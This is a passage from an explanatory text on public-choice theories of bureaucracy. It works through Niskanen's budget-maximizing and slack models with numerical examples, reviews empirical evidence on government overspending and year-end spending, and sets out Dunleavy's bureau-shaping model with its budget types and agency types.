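The formula also implies that a sponsor can make its budget problem worse by restricting perks alone. Suppose stricter rules on travel and offices cut γ₂ from 0.8 to 0.3 for the official whose β and γ are both 1. His γ falls to 0.5, so he produces 30 units instead of 26.7. Slack falls by 111, but the budget rises by 144, because he now prefers to spend more of the money on output. To avoid this, the sponsor would also have to bargain harder over the budget or judge him by something other than the size of his output.

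Setting γ to zero reproduces the 1971 result only when costs limit the budget. If d is 0.25, the budget-maximizer of 1971 stops at 50 units, because producing more would reduce the budget. An official who values output itself produces 64 units and accepts a budget of 2,304 instead of 2,500. Anthony Downs, an economist who wrote about bureaucracy in the 1960s, had called officials devoted to their bureau's work "zealots". By 1996 Niskanen thought one could describe them as maximizing output and drop the assumption about budgets. He also believed zealots usually lose to colleagues and politicians who benefit from spending slack in other ways.

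By then he considered slack the better general assumption and his original model a special case. He summarized the consequences as a budget that is too large, production that is always inefficient and output that may be too low. The 1975 formula cannot produce output that is too low, because output in it never falls below the efficient level. Output could be too low if the bureau had to charge a single price per unit, as an ordinary monopoly does. The example bureau would then get the most slack by selling about 13 units at 73 each, since it would have to cut the price of every unit to sell more. Its slack would be 533 instead of 800, because it could no longer charge the sponsor the full value of every unit.

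### How rival suppliers limit slack

A sponsor does not need to know the bureau's minimum cost if it can buy the same service elsewhere. Niskanen clarified in 1975 that the demand curve in his model represents what the sponsor wants from this particular bureau, after subtracting what other suppliers, or the same bureau under different managers, could provide. The official can therefore capture only the value that the sponsor would lose without him and his team.

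For an official who wants only slack, Niskanen calculated slack as a share of minimum cost:

(B − C) / C = (a − c)(b + d) / [2bc + d(a + c)].

In the example this equals 1, or 100 percent. If an outside supplier offers any quantity at a constant price, the sponsor will pay the bureau no more than that price for each unit. The value curve becomes a straight line, so b is zero, a is the outside price and the formula shrinks to

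(B − C) / C = (a − c) / (a + c).

If the outside price is 50, the bureau does best by supplying 15 units. It receives 750 for work that costs 525, so its slack is 225, or 43 percent of cost. At an outside price of 30, it supplies 5 units for 150, and slack falls to 25, or 20 percent of cost. As the outside price approaches 20, roughly the cost of the bureau's first unit, slack almost disappears, even though the official's motives have not changed.

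Niskanen credited Thompson with the idea that sponsors might approve a constant budget per unit. This protects the sponsor only if it can find the right price. If the sponsor set the price at 100, the bureau would supply 40 units for 4,000 that could be produced for 2,400, and slack would still be 67 percent of that lower cost. An outside supplier would give the sponsor a price for comparison, but a service such as national defense may not have an outside supplier.

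### Politicians who share the slack

Sponsors without a rival supplier can still look for waste. Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe argued in a 1975 article that legislatures use tools such as direct inspection, duplicate bureaus and information from junior officials. These tools cost money, so a sensible legislature uses them only until the next inspection would cost as much as it saved, which leaves some excess in place. Breton and Wintrobe thought overproduction was cheaper to catch than overspending on each unit, so most of the remaining loss would be slack.

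Niskanen replied that this depends on who does the checking. A committee whose members want more of a service has little reason to restrain the bureau's output, but it has as much reason as any other committee to stop the bureau wasting money, because its members would rather spend the savings on more output. He therefore expected such committees to direct relatively more of their scrutiny at production costs. He allowed for one exception, where a bureau might use some of its slack to buy more expensive labor or supplies from the members' own districts.

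Even a committee that wants to cut waste may do little about it. Niskanen modeled a legislator who wants to win the next election and divides her time between helping her district and scrutinizing bureaus. Her voters receive only a small share of any saving, in proportion to the taxes they pay. The waste she tolerates is inversely proportional to the square root of that share. An average US congressional district pays about 1/435 of federal taxes, so waste per unit could be almost 21 times what it would be if her district received the entire saving. Niskanen thought the real loss was smaller, because party leaders can reward members who scrutinize bureaus.

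By 1996 Niskanen treated his earlier exception as the normal case, with officials and politicians bargaining over slack. Politicians threaten closer scrutiny, and the official gives them jobs and contracts for their districts in exchange for freedom to spend the rest. Neither side has enough reason to reduce the total. The theory cannot predict how they will divide it, because that depends on what each side knows and what it could do without the other. This account explains why an active sponsor might leave a bureau wasteful, but it also makes waste harder to attribute, since an unnecessary regional office may reflect an official's taste for staff or a legislator's wish for local jobs.

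### Will slack grow as a country gets richer?

Migué and Bélanger also predicted that slack would become more important over time, because people value public services more as they earn more, which gives officials room to increase both their budgets and their slack. Cullis and Jones concluded the opposite in 1984. They assumed that officials maximize budgets and that public services become steadily more expensive relative to other goods, because productivity rises more slowly in government. Higher costs use up the money that a budget-maximizer would otherwise waste, just as the example bureau has nothing left to waste when d is above 0.6.

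Wyckoff (1990), in *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, tried to settle the question by examining how much slack an official must give up to enlarge his budget. While the budget is small, he can increase both. After slack peaks, each further dollar of budget reduces it, until none is left at the largest affordable budget. An official who wants only slack chooses the budget at which slack peaks, a budget-maximizer chooses the largest budget, and one who wants both chooses a budget in between.

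At 30 units, the example bureau has a budget of 2,100 and slack of 600, and another dollar of budget costs about a dollar of slack. Suppose the public gets richer and a rises from 100 to 120. At the point on the new curve where slack is the same share of the budget, another dollar of budget costs about $1.23 of slack, so the official shifts toward slack. Rising costs have the opposite effect in this example. If c rises from 20 to 30 while a stays at 100, another dollar of budget costs only about 52 cents of slack at that same share.

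Wyckoff criticized earlier work for relying on straight demand curves like the one in this example, and built his model from the sponsor's preferences. He showed that the shift toward slack must dominate if the growth rate of the sponsor's income, divided by the growth rate of the bureau's costs, exceeds the share of income the sponsor spends on the bureau. American national income had grown by about 3.1 percent a year over four decades, and he put the rise in the relative cost of public services at no more than 2.5 percent. The ratio was therefore above 1, and even defense had never taken more than 15 percent of national income since the Second World War. He concluded that modern federal bureaus should be close to the point where slack is greatest.

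In his view, closer monitoring would not reverse this. As extra budget becomes more costly to the sponsor relative to extra slack, the sponsor gains more from watching the size of the budget and less from looking for waste in it. He thought it would be much easier to raise the salaries of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by 10 percent than to raise the whole Pentagon budget by the same percentage.

Wyckoff derived these predictions from growth rates and did not measure slack in any bureau. They also assume that what an official wants depends only on the ratio of slack to budget, so an official who became more attached to size as his bureau grew could behave differently. Wyckoff limited the argument to services without close substitutes, because people who can get a similar service by moving to another city may gain better alternatives as they get richer.

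### Why output does not reveal slack

A sponsor that knew all the costs would order 20 units from the example bureau, and an official who wants only slack delivers exactly 20. If the sponsor checks only the quantity, it will find nothing wrong, although it has paid twice the minimum cost. To detect the slack, it needs to know that minimum.

Legislators can find out what some purchases should cost. Gill, in *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction* (1995), describes a model by Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen in which legislators know more about a bureau's activities than about its final output. It is easier for members of Congress to learn what a tank should cost than how much safer it makes the country. They can then object to an overpriced tank, but they can't infer from its cost how many people the army needs at headquarters.

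Internal administration is especially hard to judge. *Outside Information and monopoly power* (1980) points out that the best procedures vary with a bureau's size and function, and that usually only its head knows how much effort supervision takes. Blythe makes a similar argument about support services such as computing. They have no obvious end product to count, they rarely attract public attention, and bureaus may regard them as their own concern rather than the legislature's. This makes them a good place for an official to keep slack.

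Waste in these services does not prove that an official wants slack. In the basic model, cheaper production increases slack, so a slack-seeker should welcome a more efficient computer as long as the sponsor does not cut the budget in response. Blythe predicted instead that slack-seekers would keep obsolete computers, while budget-maximizers would buy efficient, modern ones. That prediction needs further assumptions about the cost of moving programs to a new machine and what the official would gain by waiting.

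Blythe also doubted whether Niskanen's 1975 model could explain much, because it covers so many motives. Any output from 20 to 40 units fits the example bureau for some combination of β and γ. Slack is part of the budget, so a growing budget could satisfy either motive, especially where nobody can define the output clearly. Researchers can test the model better if they can estimate minimum costs or compare officials with different reward structures. If tastes, costs and the sponsor's demand are the same, officials whose pay and perks depend more on output should produce more of it and keep less slack.

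## Do public agencies look more like budget-maximizers or slack-seekers?

A budget that is too large could reflect either motive, since the example bureau gets more than the minimum cost of the efficient output whether its head wants the largest budget or only slack. The budget-maximizer turns all of the money into output, while the slack-seeker delivers the efficient output at twice the minimum cost. Choosing between the models therefore takes evidence on output, on the cost of a given output, or on what officials gain from their budgets.

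Output is the hardest of these to study. Niskanen wrote in 1975 that he knew of no study of whether bureaus produce too much, and that he had failed to devise a decisive test. A researcher would have to know how much the legislature would have ordered if it had known the minimum cost. He guessed that the American post office ran more rural routes and delivered more magazines than Congress as a whole would have chosen, but did not deliver too much ordinary city mail. Dollery and Hamburger later examined Australia's federal bureaus from 1982 to 1992 in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, and noted that direct tests using aggregate data had still been inconclusive.

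Most research deals with spending, pay and costs. *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects appraisals of the budget-maximizing model and evidence about it. Niskanen considered one of its chapters, Kiewiet's *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, the fullest summary of the quantitative work.

### Evidence of overspending

The most striking test in Niskanen's 1975 article used election results. Extra spending should win votes for the party in power if the government spends less than voters want, and lose votes if it already spends too much. Niskanen examined the 20 US presidential elections from 1896 to 1972, allowing for economic growth, war and whether the president himself was running. He estimated that a 10 percent rise in real federal spending per head over four years reduced the incumbent party's share of the vote by about 0.8 percentage points, while the same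 rise in federal revenue reduced it by about 1.4 points.

Niskanen then compared these losses with the votes gained from economic growth. At 1974 levels, it would have taken $8.86 billion of extra national product to offset the votes lost through $10 billion of extra federal spending, so he inferred that voters valued that spending at only $1.14 billion. The estimates were similar for earlier and later elections and for both parties, but 20 elections are few for an equation with four explanatory variables, and he did not treat the result as final.

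Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't distinguish between the two models, because a taxpayer has the same reason to object whether the extra money pays for services she doesn't want or for idle staff. The estimate also can't show that officials caused the overspending, since presidents and members of Congress may have wanted it.

By 1996 Niskanen thought the strongest evidence for his general approach came from Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's research on school districts in Oregon and New York. A school board proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, the district falls back on a base budget. Voters who find the base budget far too small will accept a proposal much larger than they would like. Spending per pupil was about 15 percent higher in districts where the base budget was too small to keep the schools running than in districts where it was enough. Miller and Moe considered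 this probably the most realistic application of Niskanen's model, because a large electorate is fairly passive and the board controls what it votes on. The result supports Niskanen's account of bargaining, but higher spending is consistent with either more teaching or more comfortable offices.

Niskanen also tested what happened when the federal government merged competing bureaus into larger departments. After the Department of Defense was created, defense spending was about 34 percent higher than his equation would otherwise have predicted, and spending on income support rose by 20 to 25 percent after a similar merger. The mergers may have given the bureaus more bargaining power, but Congress may also have created the departments because it wanted more of these services. Niskanen acknowledged that his test could not rule this out.

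Another test is how spending responds to costs. A budget-maximizer who can charge the sponsor the full value of every unit never expands output past the point where his budget starts to fall. If the example bureau's c rises from 20 to 30, it cuts output from 40 units to 35, and its budget drops from 2,400 to 2,275. In such cases the price elasticity of demand is above 1, meaning that a 1 percent rise in price reduces the quantity by more than 1 percent. Conybeare reported a survey by Thomas McGuire in which only six of 19 estimated elasticities were above 1. Most of the bureaus therefore seemed to produce more than the budget-maximizing output, and Conybeare concluded that the evidence gave the model little support.

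Niskanen read the evidence more favorably, although he admitted that it was mixed. He and Conybeare cited the same 1972 study of state and local services in support of opposite conclusions. The test does not favor the slack model over budget maximization, because an official who wants only slack would respond to the same cost increase by cutting output from 20 units to 17.5, and his budget would fall from 1,600 to about 1,444. Low elasticities are evidence against both models if the official can charge the full value of his output. They could instead mean that he cannot charge that much, which fits McGuire's suggestion that the sponsors of local bureaus know more and take a larger part in budget decisions.

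### What officials gain and what they say they want

Niskanen later doubted the link between budgets and salaries, partly because of a finding in a 1989 article by Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap. *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats* (Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée, 2013) cites the same article to support the point that officials are hard to dismiss. An official with a secure job and a salary that barely depends on the budget has little financial reason to fight for a larger budget.

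This finding weakens the budget-maximizing model more than the slack model, because a slack-seeker benefits mainly through perks and easier work. However, it doesn't account for the rank and influence that may come with a large bureau. A weak average relationship could also hide differences between agencies. Breton and Wintrobe argued that growth matters more to specialists who cannot advance by moving elsewhere, like the military officers Niskanen had in mind.

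Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the American public's views on government spending with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of federal career managers. According to Government Executive (2002), the executives were more likely than the public to want higher spending on only two of 15 programs, the environment and foreign aid. Forty-seven percent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives. Dolan found that the executives tended to be more frugal than the public even about their own departments' work.

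The survey makes it hard to believe that all officials want government to grow. It is weaker evidence about how they behave in budget negotiations, because an executive who thinks the country spends too much may still defend her own office's budget. It also doesn't favor the slack model, since slack-seekers too want more money than their work requires.

### Doing the same work for less

Comparisons of the cost of the same service under public and private owners come closer to measuring slack. Niskanen summarized several in a 1975 article. A public fire department had unit costs 88 percent higher than a private one, and public refuse collection cost 43 percent more than private collection. Australia had a public airline and a private one with nearly identical routes, timetables and aircraft. The private airline carried 104 percent more freight and mail and 22 percent more passengers per hour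 of labor.

Miller and Moe observed that research of this kind had added to the influence of Niskanen's 1971 book, although high costs are the normal result in the slack model and only a special case in Niskanen's.

A cheaper service may also be of lower quality. Niskanen cited a study of mutual insurance companies, which resemble bureaus because their managers cannot keep the surplus. The mutual companies spent 15 percent more than shareholder-owned insurers on processing a claim and took 60 percent longer, but their error rate was 55 percent lower. Niskanen reported that preventing these errors cost far more than it was worth, which would make the extra accuracy a form of excess output. Counting only the number of claims would have made all of the additional cost look like slack.

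If officials shared the taste for staff of Williamson's managers, one would expect their bureaus to employ many people relative to their equipment. But in Niskanen's figures from the early 1960s, federal civilian agencies had about $28,000 of capital per employee, compared with $12,000 in private industry and $4,400 in private services. He warned that the figures were not strictly comparable, and Conybeare cited a study that found Virginia's public universities less capital-intensive than private ones. Slack can also take the form of unnecessary equipment, so neither result settles the question.

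Competition seems to lower agencies' costs. Conybeare cited a study of Los Angeles in which local governments that bought services from outside had lower budgets than those that used their own bureaus. Another study he cited found that Canada's public railroad became more efficient because it had to compete with a private one. Niskanen found a similar pattern inside the federal government. Between 1967 and 1971, output per employee grew by 1.25 percent a year in services delivered to the public, 3.24 percent in support services and 5.38 percent in industrial work such as repairs. Industrial work was much easier to compare across bureaus or contract out than services to the public. Slack would be easier to hide where such comparisons are difficult, but new machinery may also have improved repair work faster than office work.

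In his reassessment, Niskanen added larger-scale figures from the 1980s. Real US defense spending rose by 60 percent without a significant improvement in readiness. Real spending per pupil in public schools rose by 40 percent, but graduation rates and test results did not improve. We would expect a budget-maximizer to spend the money on more output, so these figures fit slack better, provided that readiness and test results are good measures of what the money was meant to buy.

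Evidence of slack does not show who wanted it. Niskanen argued that waste which stays in public view for years without a political response probably serves some political purpose. Hidden waste is more likely to be the bureau's own doing, but researchers cannot easily measure it. He conceded that he did not know how to write a testable hypothesis that would separate the politicians' share of the waste from the officials' share.

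### The rush to spend at the end of the year

Many agencies must return any money they have not spent by the end of the financial year. In 2005, the Pentagon's inspector general examined 75 purchases scheduled for the end of the previous financial year and judged 74 of them hastily planned or improperly funded. The auditors had selected these purchases, so the proportion may not apply to all year-end spending. They also found that the Pentagon had "parked" $2 billion of unspent money in an account for information technology, apparently to spend it later without Congress noticing.

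Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney's 2017 analysis of US federal procurement provides broader evidence. As Khalil, Kim and Lawarree (2019) report in *Use It or Lose It*, spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, so that week accounted for nearly 9 percent of annual spending. Projects begun at the end of the year also had significantly lower quality scores. Liebman and Mahoney calculated that letting agencies keep unspent money for the following year could raise the value of spending by up to 13 percent.

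The spending rush is hard to reconcile with Niskanen's usual budget-maximizer, who promises so much output that he has nothing left over. An official who does have money left could spend it because he enjoys what it buys, as the slack model assumes, or because he fears that returning it would lead the sponsor to cut his next budget. A conscientious manager who cannot predict her costs may also hold money back for emergencies, then buy lower-priority items if none comes. The rush alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

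The theory of Khalil and colleagues describes an official who cares about both the work and the leftover money. He has a fixed budget B and produces output X at a cost of cX²/2. His satisfaction is

X − cX²/2 + k(B − cX²/2)

where k, between 0 and 1, measures how much he values unspent money compared with the net value of the work. If the budget is large enough, he chooses X = 1 / ((1 + k)c). Suppose that c is 0.01 and the budget is 50. An official who cared only about the work would produce 100 units and spend the whole budget on them. With k at 0.25, he produces 80 units for 32 and keeps 18 for other purposes. Because the budget is fixed, slack here comes at the expense of output, which falls below the efficient level of 100. Niskanen's 1975 formula could not produce this result, because there the official could obtain more money by promising more output.

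Khalil and colleagues used this model to ask whether agencies should be able to carry money over to the next year. They assumed that costs may turn out high or low, and that careful planning by the official makes low costs more likely. An official who can carry money over can respond to high costs by waiting a year and hoping for lower ones. This prevents some waste, but it also gives him less reason to plan well in the first year. An official who has to spend the money now can't wait, so if he cares about his agency's work, he plans harder to avoid wasting money on a year-end spree.

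Taking the money back therefore works best when officials are highly motivated or their budgets are large. Khalil and colleagues did not test this theoretical argument against data. They cite a survey of Pentagon finance and contracting staff in which 75 percent favored being able to carry money over.

Their most vivid example is from Alabama, where sheriffs could until recently legally keep unspent money for prisoners' meals. Two sheriffs bought a truckload of cheap sausages and served corn dogs at every meal for about three months, and another used leftover food money to buy a beach house for $740,000. These few cases are extreme, but they illustrate Niskanen's 1975 point about reward structures. Officials who could turn slack into income found savings, at the prisoners' expense, that most bureau heads have no personal reason to look for.

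### How the sponsor changes the result

Differences in slack between bureaus may depend more on their sponsors than on their officials. This follows from Breton and Wintrobe's point that a sponsor stops paying for inspections once another would cost more than it saves. Suppose that the first inspection would save 100, the second 90 and so on down to 10 for the tenth, and that each costs 35. The sponsor buys seven inspections, which cost 245 and save 490, and leaves the remaining 60 of waste in place.

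If each inspection cost 75 instead, the sponsor would buy only three and leave 280 of waste in place. A researcher comparing the two bureaus might conclude that the second had a greedier head, although the only difference was that its work cost more to inspect.

Evidence about output has the same problem. In Miller and Moe's analysis, the same budget-maximizing official ended up with 1,250 or 800, depending on how the committee bargained, so a modest budget does not prove that he had modest aims. They concluded that government growth depends mainly on how the legislature oversees bureaus and organizes its own committees, and that competition and privatization would not necessarily help.

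Conybeare reached a similar conclusion by comparing bureaus with markets. If the example bureau has to charge a single price for every unit, its budget is largest at 25 units. A competitive industry with the same demand and costs would produce about 26.7, so handing the service to private firms would slightly increase output, contrary to what Niskanen's model predicts. Conybeare added that waste reduces overproduction, because a bureau with inflated costs can afford less output. Evidence of inefficiency therefore weakens Niskanen's original claim that bureaus produce too much.

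Sponsors' rules show what they expect from officials. *Controlando al "burócrata maximizador del presupuesto"* (Cornejo Rallo, 2021) describes how Chile's budget office limits the number of people an agency may employ and its total spending on them. Agency heads can still promote contract staff to higher grades. When someone resigns, they can cover these raises for a while with the salary saved before a replacement arrives, but the higher grades increase the agency's costs in later years. In 2020, Chile began requiring agencies to submit planned hires and promotions for approval.

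Cornejo Rallo sees these controls as a sign that Niskanen's budget-maximizer is still relevant. But the controls would be just as useful against a slack-seeker, since limits on staff and grades restrict how an agency spends its money as well as how much it gets. The Chilean example also suggests how slack-seeking could look like budget-maximizing. A manager who uses temporary slack to reward his staff creates a permanent need for a larger budget, even if he never wanted a larger agency.

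On balance, the evidence favors slack over budget maximization, but it is much stronger on costs than on motives. The cost comparisons contradict the basic 1971 model's prediction of efficient production, and the weak link between budgets and salaries removes one of the main reasons to expect officials to pursue growth. But most of this evidence is equally consistent with officials who want slack alone and officials who want both slack and output. Distinguishing between the two would require measuring a bureau's minimum cost, its sponsor's demand and its head's rewards together, and none of these studies did that.

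## Why might senior officials prefer to reshape their agency?

In the models so far, a single head decides what each bureau asks for, but real departments have many senior officials. In 1980, more than 800 people held posts in the top three ranks of the British civil service, or about 17 in each of 47 departments. Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, cited these figures and criticized earlier economic theories for being vague about what officials want and for treating every bureau as a hierarchy that delivers a service itself, as an army or a post office does. He developed his alternative in articles on the British central state in 1989 and in a 1991 book, *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice*.

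Dollery and Hamburger recount that Dunleavy set out to demolish the economic approach to bureaucracy and ended up producing a new version of it. In his model, officials are still self-interested, and governments still depend on them for information about costs. But an agency's behavior is the combined result of decisions by many officials, with those nearest the top having the most influence, and it may be something none of them wanted.

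Britain also differs from the United States in who requests a department's budget. The economist Alan Peacock pointed out in 1987 that a British department's minister, rather than its senior civil servants, presents its spending plans to the Chancellor of the Exchequer and can appeal to the Cabinet. Unlike Niskanen's bureaucrat, a minister may not want to maximize the department's budget.

### Who gains from a larger budget, and who does the work

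Everyone in a department can benefit from a larger budget, including those who did nothing to win it. Dunleavy therefore treated a budget campaign as a problem of collective action, where people share the gains of an effort but bear its costs individually. An official joins the campaign only if

p × G > K

where G is her net gain if the budget rises, p is how much her own effort raises the chance of that happening, and K is the cost of her effort. The cost isn't multiplied by p because she pays it whether or not the campaign succeeds. Anthony Downs had used the same reasoning to ask why citizens vote, and the economist Mancur Olson had used it to ask why people join interest groups.

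Suppose a larger budget would be worth $10,000 to each of five senior officials, and each one who campaigns for it raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Campaigning takes time and makes enemies, which each official would pay $3,000 to avoid. An official who campaigns alone has an expected gain of $1,000, so she is $2,000 worse off. If all five campaign, the chance of success rises by 50 points and each is $2,000 better off. But any one of them would do better to stop, because the other four's campaigning would still give her an expected gain of $4,000 at no cost to her.

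As Dollery and Hamburger explain, Dunleavy thought that a larger budget disproportionately benefits junior staff, while senior officials do most of the work of securing it. The staff who most want growth can therefore do little to bring it about. For example, a clerk might gain $20,000 from the promotion that a larger budget would bring. If his lobbying raises the chance of a larger budget by a tenth of a percentage point, his expected gain from lobbying is only $20.

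Growth can also have drawbacks for officials. It may limit conflict inside an agency but make the agency slower to change. Dunleavy counted such drawbacks in G rather than in K, the cost of campaigning. An official might therefore stay out of a campaign even when K is close to zero, because she doubts that she would enjoy running a larger agency.

The free-rider argument is weaker in a bureau that one person dominates, because she can be fairly sure that her efforts will matter and can order her subordinates to help. It is also weaker where officials prepare the yearly budget request as part of their job, since asking for a little more then takes little extra effort.

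### Four ways to count a budget

Dunleavy's second argument is that officials gain much more from some parts of a budget than from others. Shaw's *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under* sets out the four budgets Dunleavy distinguished. The core budget pays for the agency's own running costs, such as salaries and rent. The bureau budget adds what the agency pays to private firms and individuals, including welfare benefits. The program budget adds money that the agency is responsible for but other public bodies spend. The super-program budget adds spending that the agency controls but other bodies fund from their own resources.

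Suppose a department that supports unemployed people spends $70 million a year on salaries and $30 million on buildings and computers. It also pays $600 million in unemployment benefits and $100 million to private training firms, and gives local councils $200 million to run job centers. The councils add $150 million from local taxes, which they must spend according to the department's rules.

| Budget | What it adds | Total, $ million |
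|---|---|---|
| Core | Salaries, buildings and computers (100) | 100 |
| Bureau | Benefits (600) and private training (100) | 800 |
| Program | Grants to councils (200) | 1,000 |
| Super-program | Councils' own spending on job centers (150) | 1,150 |

The core budget provides most of what officials are supposed to like about a large budget. It pays for better offices and for new posts, which matter most to people waiting for promotion. The rest of the bureau budget can give senior officials influence over firms that want contracts. But pressure to deliver more can also leave an agency dependent on its contractors, as Dunleavy found in his research on postwar British public housing.

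Officials gain less from money that other public bodies spend, though they may keep some of it. When staff of British local councils did work for bodies such as police or water authorities, they regularly charged 15 to 25 percent of the program budget for administration. But politicians and the public examine the program budget more closely than any other budget. A senior official who wants it to grow must defend the whole increase, even though only a small part may reach her own agency.

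Dunleavy thought that both Downs and Niskanen had moved between these meanings of "budget" without noticing. Niskanen mostly meant the bureau budget when explaining how officials behave, but the program budget when explaining why the state grows. In the example, doubling the government's grants to councils would raise the program budget by $200 million without changing the department's own staff or offices. Public spending would rise, but the officials would have had little reason to campaign for it.

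His third argument is that a larger budget seldom raises a senior official's pay much. Salary depends on grade, so the official would need a promotion, and those near the top have few promotions left. This fits the weak link between budgets and salaries that had made Niskanen doubt his own assumption. Senior officials who cannot do much to raise their pay have more reason to care about what their daily work is like.

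### Which agencies still want to grow

If these arguments are right, senior officials gain most from growth in agencies where the core budget makes up most of the program budget. Dunleavy's 1985 classification had five main types of agency: delivery, regulatory, transfer, contracts and control. He later added taxing, trading and servicing agencies. The table follows Dollery and Hamburger's account of the eight types, with an invented example for each.

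| Type | What it does | Example | Core budget as a share of program budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Produces a service with its own staff | Prison service | Large |
| Regulatory | Limits what people, firms or other bureaus may do | Food safety inspectorate | Large |
| Taxing | Collects revenue | Customs office | Large |
| Trading | Sells goods or services, fully or partly as a business | State printing works | Usually large |
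| Servicing | Supplies other public bodies without charging them | Government property office | Usually large |
| Transfer | Pays money to individuals or firms | Pensions office | Very small |
| Contracts | Plans and manages work that private firms carry out | Road-building ministry | Small |
| Control | Passes money to other public bodies and supervises them | Ministry that funds local schools | Small |

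The ratio of core budget to program budget determines how much extra spending officials must win to get anything for themselves. Suppose a transfer agency's core budget stays at 5 percent of its program budget as both grow. To gain $5 million for staff and offices, its officials must persuade the government to spend another $100 million. In a delivery agency where the ratio is 80 percent, an increase of $6.25 million would be enough. New Zealand's Department of Social Welfare was close to the first case in 1998, when payments to individuals made up nearly 95 percent of its bureau budget.

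Growth should therefore appeal to senior officials in delivery, regulatory, taxing, trading and servicing agencies, and much less to those in transfer, contracts and control agencies. *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (Dunleavy, 2019) contrasts defense, where top officials may provide too much, with welfare, where they may let queues form or cut budgets too far.

An agency with a high ratio of core budget to program budget can still be small. A regulator can make others pay for most of what it wants done. A food inspectorate might spend $20 million on its own staff while its rules cost food companies $500 million. Its core budget could be nearly all of its program budget, but its influence would depend far more on its rules than on either. Its officials might therefore prefer stricter rules to more money. The ratio also varies among trading agencies, because those that buy expensive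 materials spend a smaller share of their budgets on their own operations.

### What senior officials are said to want

In Dunleavy's account, senior officials like innovative policy work and want to be close to political power. They prefer small units with few layers of hierarchy, plenty of discretion and offices near the seat of government. They dislike routine management and would rather not run large organizations that deliver services or pay benefits. In the 1991 book, he described the priorities of British officials as advising ministers, managing relations with Parliament, organizing legislation and regulations, and moving money around.

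British public housing shows how a smaller program can make work more interesting. At the height of the building boom in 1966–67, local councils' own architects designed only half of new public homes, and private firms' architects designed the rest. By 1973 the program had shrunk by half, but the council architects' share had risen to 75 percent, so their output had fallen by only about a quarter. In Birmingham, council architects spent the late 1960s landscaping and drafting and supervising contracts, but by the mid-1970s they were again designing most of their department's housing. These architects were mostly middle-ranking and hadn't asked for the cut, so the case shows that officials can benefit from a smaller budget, but not that they seek one.

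Dunleavy also cited American figures that suggest a shift away from routine work. Between 1959 and 1978, the share of federal employees in the bottom four of 18 grades fell from 40 to 21 percent, while the share in the top five rose from 6.5 to 14 percent. Total employment grew only from 2.24 to 2.48 million. These figures are consistent with senior officials filling their agencies with people like themselves, but they could also result from machines replacing clerks, or from managers using higher grades to raise their staff's pay.

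Vivien Lowndes objected in a 1996 article that Dunleavy had not shown that senior officials hold the values on his list. He said administrative sociologists commonly cited such values but gave no references to their work. Lowndes argued that anyone unwilling to take the list on trust would have to find out what officials value before testing the rest of the model.

Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) suggest in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* that Dunleavy might reject this demand because of his view of evidence. He relied almost entirely on figures for departments' budgets and did not interview officials, who may misremember or misrepresent their reasons. Many economists share this suspicion. Milton Friedman said that asking businessmen to explain their decisions was about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they had lived so long. On this view, a list of preferences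 is good enough if it predicts what agencies do.

Budget figures alone cannot show why a department became smaller, because different motives can produce the same figures. Its officials might have wanted more interesting work, or its minister might have wanted to save money. Knowing what the officials preferred helps to distinguish between these explanations.

Marsh and colleagues tried to find out by interviewing 77 serving and retired senior civil servants from four British departments between 1996 and 1998. Some enjoyed management, while others had no interest in it. A former member of the prime minister's Efficiency Unit recalled officials in the 1980s who had wanted to manage but had not been given the chance. The sample contained a high proportion of people from the top ranks, so it was not representative of the senior civil service, but it was useful here because Dunleavy argued that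 those ranks had the most power to reshape their departments.

The interviews also cast doubt on the distinction between policy and management. A permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs a British department, administers the department, manages its policymaking, and occasionally works on a policy directly. One very senior official thought managing policymaking was the hardest management task of all. Marsh and colleagues found that policy work became a smaller part of the job as officials rose, and that people several grades below the top did most of it. Many ambitious officials would therefore have had reason to avoid promotion if they wanted policy work above everything else.

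On Dunleavy's behalf, Marsh and colleagues reply that managing policy is innovative, prestigious work that keeps officials close to ministers, so it is not the kind of management that officials in his model want to escape. He could revise the model to say that they dislike running routine services but enjoy managing policy. This would answer the objection but make the model harder to disprove, unless he stated in advance which management jobs count as unpleasant. Shaw objects that Dunleavy treats preferences as fixed and so cannot explain officials whose tastes differ or change.

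### Five ways to reshape an agency

An official who dislikes her work can look for a better post, and Dunleavy expected most officials to start there. They choose careers that will take them to a suitable rank in a suitable agency. Those who stay can also try to change the agency itself. Marsh and colleagues list the five strategies in his model, to which the examples here are additions:

1. Officials can reorganize the agency internally. They might put all its benefit offices into one division with a separate manager, so that the policy staff no longer deal with them.
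2. They can change how people work, perhaps by automating routine cases and recruiting more analysts.
3. They can redefine the agency's relations with outside partners. A department that checks its training firms every week might instead agree on targets with them once a year.
4. They can compete with other bureaus, for instance over which department will draft an important new law.
5. They can hive off troublesome low-level work to another public body, or contract it out to a private firm.

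Hiving-off can change an agency most, because it removes both the work and the people who do it. Shaw points out that internal reorganization can make this easier. Once a service has its own managers, staff and accounts, a government can move it elsewhere without taking the rest of the department apart.

Cuts can give officials a chance to use these strategies. If the government insists on savings, senior officials can give up routine services and protect the policy staff. Dunleavy argued that there was strong pressure inside departments for changes that most people saw as imposed from outside. Senior officials could get the work they preferred while helping ministers who wanted to reduce public spending.

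Shaw objects that the model pays too little attention to the power of ministers, as do Marsh and colleagues. Officials may be able to rearrange their own offices, but they usually need a minister's approval to move a large service to another organization, and they may need a new law. This makes a senior official's p small in the earlier formula. A defender of Dunleavy can answer that officials don't need much freedom when ministers already want the change, because they only have to supply a workable plan and not obstruct it. This reply makes the model depend on what politicians want, and a later version by the political scientist Oliver James includes the limits that politicians set.

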